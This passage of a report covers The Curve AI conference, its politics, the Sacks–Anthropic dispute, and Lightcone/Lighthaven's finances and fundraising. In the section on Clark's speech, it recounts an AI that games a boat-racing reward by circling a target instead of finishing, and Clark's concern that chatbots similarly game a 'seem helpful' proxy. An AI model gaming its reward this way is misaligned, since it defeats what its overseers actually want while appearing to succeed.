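Achiam asked what rapid progress would do to society, leaving aside the argument about dates. He based the talk on a thread from January 2025, which he reproduced with a recording in *The Challenge of the Intelligence Age*. He argued that politics, markets and personal relationships look stable but rest on assumptions that AI could undermine, such as people's need for one another's labour and company. He said the change would appear first in the prices of goods and work, then in the strategies of companies and countries, and finally in philosophy,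 as people asked what they were for in a world where machines could do everything they cared about.

The discussion ranged from a culture war over whether AIs are persons to who should govern space. Mowshowitz praised much of the talk and accepted that Achiam had openly assumed people would solve the problem of making AI do what they intend. He objected that Achiam also seemed to assume, without saying so, that AI would not become capable enough to cause larger problems. Pariser criticised the company employees' visions of the future more generally, finding them interesting but detached from any sense of history or politics.

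### A coalition to govern AI

Much of the private conversation was about a possible political deal, which Anton Leicht calls a "grand bargain" in *A Coalition For The Future*. Congress would regulate the most powerful AI models, as safety advocates wanted. In return, federal law would override many of the state AI laws disliked by accelerationists, who favour faster development. Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, thought both groups should hurry, because he expected politicians to exploit fears about AI and the specialists to lose influence as the public took more interest. Few people he spoke to would have refused the deal if they could have signed it themselves.

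The obstacle was distrust among the many guests who had fought one another over SB 1047, a failed California safety bill. Each side suspected the other of planning to cheat. Liccardo expected Congress to pass some version of federal preemption, though without the votes of colleagues in close races. Over the next few weeks, Leicht saw evidence of both conflict and conciliation. Safety advocates issued a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, and accelerationists attacked Anthropic over another California law, SB 53. But Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser, wrote a conciliatory post, and many safety advocates replied in kind.

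In *Reflections on The Curve*, the institute's collection of guests' comments, Clark saw the makings of another alliance, between Bay Area safety researchers and the hard right, because both feared that AI could badly damage society. Joe Allen, who writes about technology for Steve Bannon's *War Room*, had the conference's most crowded session, according to Pariser. Leicht's plan depends on safety advocates allying with other believers in technology and keeping their distance from a populist backlash. They could hardly do that while also allying with Allen's audience, which would mean embracing the backlash.

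### Clark's speech and Sacks's reply

Clark gave the closing talk, "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". Shakeel Hashim, who moderated it, described it that week in Transformer's *We're all behind The Curve*. Clark published the text on 13 October, describing it as remarks given at the conference, so he evidently presented it there first.

In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark recalled that as a child he saw frightening shapes in the dark, then turned on the light and found they were only clothes on a chair. With AI, he said, people turn on the light and find real creatures. His optimism was chiefly a belief that the technology would go very far, very soon. For a decade he had watched more computing power produce abilities that nobody had designed, and he saw no technical obstacle ahead.

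Clark's fear followed from that belief. In 2016, he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, wrote about an AI that OpenAI had trained to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for its score. The AI circled endlessly through the same high-score target, crashing into walls and setting itself on fire, and never finished the race. Clark argued that a chatbot trained to seem helpful has the same weakness, since its reward is only a rough stand-in for what people want. He added that Anthropic's newest model showed more signs of being aware of its own situation, and that AI was beginning to write parts of the systems used to build its successors. He predicted that such a system would surely start to think for itself about how it might want to be designed, though none did so yet.

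The boat shows that training can produce behaviour nobody intended. It is much weaker evidence for Clark's prediction that AI will form its own views about its design, which he followed with the milder claim that he could not rule it out. He also said his case did not depend on AI being conscious.

Clark proposed that specialists spend less time persuading the public and more time listening to it, and that people force AI companies to disclose information about whatever worried them, such as job losses or harm to children. When the first questioner asked why he was building the thing he feared, Clark replied, in Pariser's summary, that Anthropic could use what it learned at the frontier to alert politicians and the public to the dangers. He acknowledged that publishing these dangers could expose the company to lawsuits, and suggested some legal protection for companies that did so. Pariser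 thought Clark was sincere but his plan was wild, like starting an oil company to warn people about oil. He added that investors who put in $100 billion generally get what they want.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's AI "czar", replied on X on 14 October that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture is when a company bends the rules to its own advantage. Sacks also called Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

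According to The Decoder, Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. A week after Sacks's post, Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Amodei had rebutted the claims and that Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, had defended Anthropic.

Sacks's two sentences did not address Clark's reasons for being afraid. Clark's remark that a public crisis gives policymakers cover for more ambitious measures does lend Sacks's suspicion some support. But in the same speech Clark asked for disclosure by companies like his own, which would be an unlikely way to burden start-ups. Even Mowshowitz, who admired the speech, had written before the dispute that Anthropic sometimes provoked the White House for little gain and at other times held back when that gained equally little.

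### What came of the weekend

Guests mostly reported new contacts and changed views. Weingarten heard dozens of ideas for protecting students and hoped to use them in training for union members. Alexandra Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy and Technology, found that people on the left and right shared her alarm at how much AI assistants will know about their users, but she wondered whether they could agree on what to do. A volunteer who helped run one of the rooms was surprised by how well informed the policy people were, and guessed that the socialising did more good than the talks.

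The institute chose which comments to publish in its collection, so they are bound to flatter the event. Independent accounts were also positive, though Lambert was struck by how little anyone said about how the models work. He also thought the guests paid too little attention to China's lead in open models, which anyone can download and run. Hashim said that leaving felt like coming back from the Moon, because people outside were worrying about whether AI was a financial bubble.

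None of these accounts mentions a law or a research project that came out of the conference. Leicht notes that Krishnan later asked for more conversations between people who expect rapid progress and sceptics like Kapoor, the kind The Curve had hosted, but he did not necessarily get the idea there. The most visible consequence was the quarrel between Sacks and Anthropic, although the organisers had wanted to bring opposing sides together.

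The institute alone hosted the third Curve, in Berkeley on 2–4 October 2026. Individual tickets cost $450 to $1,200, with discounts for people who could not afford them. In its notice for the event, the institute announced Krishnan, who had by then left the White House, as one of the speakers. The fuller list also included Clark, Allen, two members of Congress, union leaders, and the head of AI policy at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

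## How Lighthaven was paid for in 2025

Lighthaven's clients paid about $3.2 million in 2025, nearly 90% of the campus's running costs. Donations covered the rest, along with most of Lightcone's other work, including LessWrong. By then few large foundations were willing or able to give, so much of the money had to come from individuals.

### How Lightcone lost its large funders

Lightcone's three main funders were once FTX's Future Fund, Open Philanthropy and SFF. The Future Fund ended when FTX went bankrupt, and FTX's estate then sued Lightcone to recover the money it had been given. Lightcone settled for $1.7 million. Habryka wrote in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, his late-2024 appeal for donations, that the settlement was around half of what FTX had given and that legal fees took another 15 per cent. These figures imply grants of roughly $3.4 million and legal fees of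 about $500,000.

Tallinn and SFF's parent organisation provided the $1.7 million as an advance on future grants. Tallinn expects to pay only half of any grant SFF recommends for Lightcone until the amount held back reaches $1.29 million. A recommended grant of $600,000 would therefore bring in $300,000 and reduce Lightcone's debt by the same amount. The debt is less than the advance because Tallinn thought the lower figure fairer. SFF grants were already hard for Lightcone to get, since about half of the advisers who recommend them must recuse themselves from decisions on Lightcone, often because they are friends with its staff.

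Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, stopped for a different reason. Its main funder, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's foundation Good Ventures, decided not to fund organisations that did almost any rationalist community-building, even as a small part of their work. Habryka blamed worries about reputation and stressed that none of his past funders had come to think less of Lightcone's work. Rose, who had handled some of the grants, wrote that because Good Ventures left the field, Open Philanthropy never decided whether to keep funding Lightcone, and he wasn't sure what it would have decided.

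Habryka estimated very roughly that two thirds of Lightcone's earlier funding was gone and that half of the remaining third would go towards the settlement, leaving a sixth. Lightcone cut its spending from about $8 million a year to $3 million. The cryptocurrency entrepreneurs Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb helped it through 2023 with $1 million each.

In its 2024 appeal, Lightcone asked for $3 million. It had about $200,000 in the bank. It would normally have needed about $2 million for the year, but its lender had agreed to postpone the $1 million of mortgage interest due in November 2024, so two payments fell in 2025. About 600 donors gave just over $2 million. Lightcone considered borrowing against the house it owned next door, but lenders offered poor terms. In mid-2025, it paid the overdue interest without a loan, using more money from SFF and a grant from the EA Infrastructure Fund,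 which supports effective altruist projects.

### The 2025 accounts

Lighthaven cost about $3.6 million in 2025, including $1 million of interest for that year, and earned about $3.2 million, leaving a gap of $400,000. Lightcone also spent $1.7 million of donations on its other projects, mainly LessWrong, and $1 million on overdue interest from the previous year. These three amounts total $3.1 million, almost exactly the year's donations. Nearly a third of donations therefore went to the previous year's interest, and only about an eighth to the campus's 2025 loss.

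The $20 million mortgage is interest-only at 5 per cent, so the $1 million paid to Tallinn's company each year does not reduce the debt.

In 2024, Habryka forecast that the campus would break even in 2025. The table compares that forecast with the figures Lightcone gave a year later.

| $ million | 2024 | 2025 forecast | 2025 reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Running costs | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
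| Interest for the year | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Result | −0.8 | 0 | −0.4 |

Revenue was $600,000 above forecast, but running costs were $1 million above. Habryka had thought he could take on far more business without spending more, because he saw many inefficiencies to remove and expected some of the 2024 costs not to recur. The 2024 and 2025 figures may allocate staff time differently, but a lack of demand was clearly not the problem.

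*Lighthaven DC*, which came out in June 2026, gives more favorable figures for 2025, with revenue of $3.25 million and an operating profit of roughly $850,000 before interest. That would mean a loss of only $150,000 after interest. Lightcone's own figures imply an operating profit of $600,000. Higher revenue accounts for $50,000 of the difference, and the other $200,000 must come from costs, which would be $2.4 million in the study and were $2.6 million in Lightcone's accounts.

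Property tax could explain the difference. Lightcone's costs included about $300,000 of it, and without it they would be $2.3 million, close enough to the study's figure given the heavy rounding. But the study gives no breakdown to confirm this, and Lightcone's figures were estimates made before the year had ended, so the final costs may have been lower. The study's numbers can't settle the question, because elsewhere it puts annual operating costs at a round $2 million, which would imply a much larger profit.

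Lightcone has applied for an exemption from the tax, a process that usually takes two or three years. If the application succeeds, Lightcone will get back whatever tax it paid while waiting, which would reduce the 2025 loss to about $100,000.

### How Lighthaven sets its prices

In 2024, Lightcone negotiated prices with many organisations it already knew by asking each for the most it would pay, meaning the price at which the organisation would be just as happy with its next-best venue. Lightcone then estimated how much hosting the event would add to its own expenses (its marginal cost) and charged the midpoint between the two amounts.

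Suppose an event would add $100,000 to Lighthaven's costs and the organiser would pay up to $200,000. The price is $150,000, so Lighthaven makes $50,000 towards fixed costs such as interest, and the organiser pays $50,000 less than the event is worth to them.

On average, organisers valued their events at about twice the marginal cost, as in this example, so each $150,000 of revenue represents $200,000 of value, a ratio of 1.33. Lightcone applied that ratio to all its 2025 event revenue, which it put at $3.1 million, to get a total value of about $4.12 million. Since the campus cost less than that, Lightcone argued that anyone who thought its clients worth funding should think Lighthaven worth funding too. By this estimate, clients got about $1 million more in value than they paid, in a year when donors covered a $400,000 loss.

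The estimate depends on organisers reporting honestly what their events were worth to them, but they save fifty cents for every dollar they understate. In the example, an organiser who reported a value of only $160,000 would pay $130,000. If organisers understate the value, the true figure is higher than Lightcone's estimate. Many organisers raised their valuations after their events, when a higher number no longer increased what they paid.

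Lightcone also assumed that the ratio held for clients who had never gone through the exercise. If events were typically worth only 1.5 times their marginal cost, the multiplier would drop from 1.33 to 1.2 and the total value to about $3.7 million, slightly more than what the campus cost. If they were worth less than about 1.4 times their marginal cost, Lighthaven would not meet its own standard of producing more value than it cost.

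The larger assumption is that the amount a client would pay measures how much good the event does. Many of the clients are charities spending donations, so a donor who doubts that a conference is useful won't find a reason to reconsider in the fact that its organisers would have paid more for the venue.

One commenter thought Lightcone was being too gentlemanly about prices. Regular clients would lose all the benefit they got from Lighthaven if it closed, so in an emergency Lightcone could charge them nearly the most they were willing to pay. Lightcone estimated that this would raise up to $1 million a year, more than twice the 2025 loss. But an organiser charged the full amount would have no reason to prefer Lighthaven to another venue, and would have a strong incentive to understate their maximum next time. Habryka did expect to raise prices in later years.

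### The December 2025 appeal

Habryka launched the second appeal, *Toss a bitcoin to your Lightcone*, on 13 December 2025, when Lightcone had less than a month's spending in the bank. It aimed to raise $3 million. About $2 million would let Lightcone carry on as before, with perhaps one more large project and one or two new staff.

Lightcone needed to raise at least $1.4 million. If it raised only that, it would mortgage the house next door, which would cost about $70,000 a year in interest and another $30,000 to $50,000 in lost income. If it raised less and had no firm promises of more, Habryka expected to close the organisation and start selling Lighthaven. He would find somewhere for LessWrong's archive, but did not expect to keep running the site on a much smaller budget.

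The campus was therefore at risk mainly because it belonged to an organisation whose other work brought in little money. The campus itself had come within $400,000 of covering its own costs, including interest.

SFF agreed to add 12.5 per cent to the first $2.6 million in donations, for a maximum of $325,000. Lightcone had applied for 25 per cent but got half that because of the settlement debt. Raising the full $2.6 million would also nearly clear the debt. Once it was cleared, Lightcone would receive SFF's grants in full.

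In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 413*, Alexander urged his readers to give, partly because Lightcone supports local meetups as well as causes that effective altruists favour. In the comments on the appeal, one couple reported giving $100,000. Another reader, worried about savings and medical bills, asked how much they owed, and Habryka advised them to give a symbolic amount and build up savings first.

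Lightcone does not appear to have published a final total. Its donation page, *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, showed $1,457,155 of a $2 million goal in June 2026. If all of that qualified for the match, SFF would have added about $182,000, for a total of roughly $1.64 million. Gifts made in other ways, such as bank transfers and private shares, could bring the total higher. Lightcone had evidently passed the closure threshold, and *Lighthaven DC* describes both appeals as successful. It is unclear whether Lightcone reached the $2 million it wanted for a normal year.

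### The arguments over donating

Mowshowitz ranked Lightcone first among the charities he had assessed, because he thought it made so many other people's work more effective. He also thought Lighthaven was by far the best event venue he had seen. He disclosed that he sat on the board of CFAR, Lightcone's former parent, and had known everyone involved for a long time.

Rose thought that people who shared Lightcone's goals could reasonably consider it one of their best options for giving. But his evidence was mostly about LessWrong, and he had no strong view on Lightcone's other projects. He also guessed that the benefit of extra money fell perhaps three to ten times faster at LessWrong than at many other charities, because its users write most of the content, though he called that number very made-up.

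There is even less survey evidence for the campus. Respondents to Open Philanthropy's 2023 survey of people in the field mentioned LessWrong about 40 times, not counting Yudkowsky's writing, and the rest of Lightcone's work about 15 times. The survey covered a period that ended in early 2023, when Lighthaven was barely in use. Habryka wrote in 2024 that it would take another two or three years to know whether the campus had improved public thinking about AI.

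A second criticism concerns whether the people Lightcone helps are worth helping. One donor who had given $100,000 in the first appeal gave nothing in the second. The donor valued LessWrong but was unenthusiastic about most conferences and about Lightcone's work on the website of a report urging the Democratic Party to moderate its policies. Ideally, in this donor's view, someone else would run Lighthaven, one or two people would maintain LessWrong, and the rest of the team would do their own research.

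Another assessment used invented numbers to compare donating to Lightcone with funding AI safety work directly. If Lightcone makes each of ten kinds of safety work 20 per cent better, and each kind is worth one point, a donation to Lightcone is worth two points. That is more than a donation to the average safety charity, at one point, but less than a donation to well-chosen policy work, if that is worth five. The better choice depends on how confident a donor is in picking the best cause directly.

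### Samin's objections and Habryka's replies

Mikhail Samin published *Reasons against donating to Lightcone Infrastructure* (2025) on 2 November, six weeks before the appeal. He was attending Inkhaven, and he explained in a later version, *Sharing information about Lightcone Infrastructure*, that he posted at the very start because he didn't want to use skills he learned there against his hosts. The post's score on LessWrong fell to −60, but a vote by LessWrong's users is not a neutral judgement of the people who run the site.

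Samin's main complaint was about whom Lighthaven serves. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had spoken there at an outside group's conference on progress. Samin reported that Habryka was also willing to rent the campus to AI companies for recruiting people to build more powerful systems, perhaps at a higher price. Some of Samin's friends regretted their donations when they heard this. They had thought they were preserving a place meant to protect humanity's future, and would not have donated to an ordinary hotel.

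When the same complaint came up under the December appeal, Habryka replied that Lighthaven seeks out clients whose work he thinks valuable and charges more, sometimes enormously more, for events he thinks harmful. He said he would probably give Google DeepMind's alignment team a discount, charge Anthropic's a small premium, and charge an OpenAI team working on capabilities far more. But he would not stop clients from inviting people he disagreed with, because a place for debate could not work if he did, and because many people have good reasons to want to talk to Altman.

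His critic then quoted a 2024 remark in which Habryka said he would rent to AI companies at a fair price, plus perhaps somewhat more as a tax. Habryka said his policy had not changed, but acknowledged that someone could reasonably have taken him to mean a modest surcharge at most. The two statements are compatible, but a donor in 2024 could not have guessed how large the premium might be. A published policy would have helped, especially since Samin's friends objected to renting to these companies at all.

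Samin also argued that Habryka was risky to work with. He had told Habryka about another group's plans so that the two could coordinate, then immediately asked him to use the information only for that purpose. A week later, Habryka refused, having already told some people, and pointed out that he had not agreed to any conditions before hearing it. Samin never identified the group or the plans, and readers on another forum complained that they couldn't judge the episode without those details.

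His last objection was that LessWrong should cost much less to run. Another critic said it could be run for a tenth or even a hundredth of what Lightcone spends. Habryka answered that nobody runs a comparable site that cheaply, and that the original LessWrong had withered even though people kept its servers running and fixed its bugs. He expected the site to die within three or four years if development slowed sharply. Outside the campus, Lightcone spends most of its money on staff, whom it aims to pay about 70 per cent of what they could earn in industry.

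### Funding the campus separately

Some readers wanted to support only part of Lightcone. One commenter would happily have recommended donations to Lighthaven but doubted that LessWrong did more good than independent blogs, and wished Lightcone would split into two or three organisations. Samin, by contrast, would have felt better about thanking LessWrong than supporting Lighthaven.

Habryka answered that restricted gifts would not change Lightcone's spending. If Lightcone plans to spend $1 million on LessWrong and receives $600,000 for it, it can use the gift there and move $600,000 of its other money elsewhere. A restriction affects spending only when the gifts for a project exceed its planned budget. He added in 2024 that his staff move between projects, so cutting one project would save little.

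This is a good reason not to earmark a gift, but it is not an argument against splitting Lighthaven from Lightcone. Lighthaven already has its own company and accounts, and by 2025 it needed far less support than the rest of Lightcone. But separating it would mean giving up the shared staff, and Habryka considers their ability to move between software and construction one of Lightcone's main strengths.

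### Finances in 2026

Lighthaven's largest tenant, MATS, paid about $1.2 million in 2025 for bookings that covered five months, which was more than a third of the campus's revenue. Lighthaven entered 2026 without MATS, which was moving its next summer programme to its own premises. Habryka expected the campus to be better off financially in the end, because MATS paid less per day than almost any other client, but he thought it would take more than a year to replace the lost revenue.

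In the meantime, new bookings were unusually valuable. Habryka estimated that for much of 2026 a $100,000 event would help Lightcone as much as a $70,000 donation, and a $40,000 event as much as a donation of about $15,000. Under the pricing rule's average terms, a $100,000 booking would leave only about $33,000 after marginal costs. His estimate is higher probably because an event on an empty weekend displaces no other customer. Replacing what MATS had paid would still take a dozen $100,000 events.

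In December 2025, Habryka forecast that revenue would still grow by $100,000 to $200,000 in 2026. By June, according to *Lighthaven DC*, the projection had risen to $3.5 million, enough to cover the year's interest in full. The study concludes that the campus now supports its parent charity. That conclusion is premature, because a venue that only just pays its interest has nothing left over for LessWrong. Autumn bookings were also sparse in June, and full-year results are not yet available.

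LessWrong will still need donations however much the campus earns. One commenter asked whether newly rich Anthropic employees might soon provide all the money needed. Habryka replied that he would not want more than about 40 per cent of Lightcone's money to come from staff at the leading AI companies, because he feared they might withdraw it together if Lightcone disagreed with them. In August 2026, Lightcone Infrastructure's donation page still listed the previous winter's fundraiser, and there was no sign of a new appeal by 5 December.
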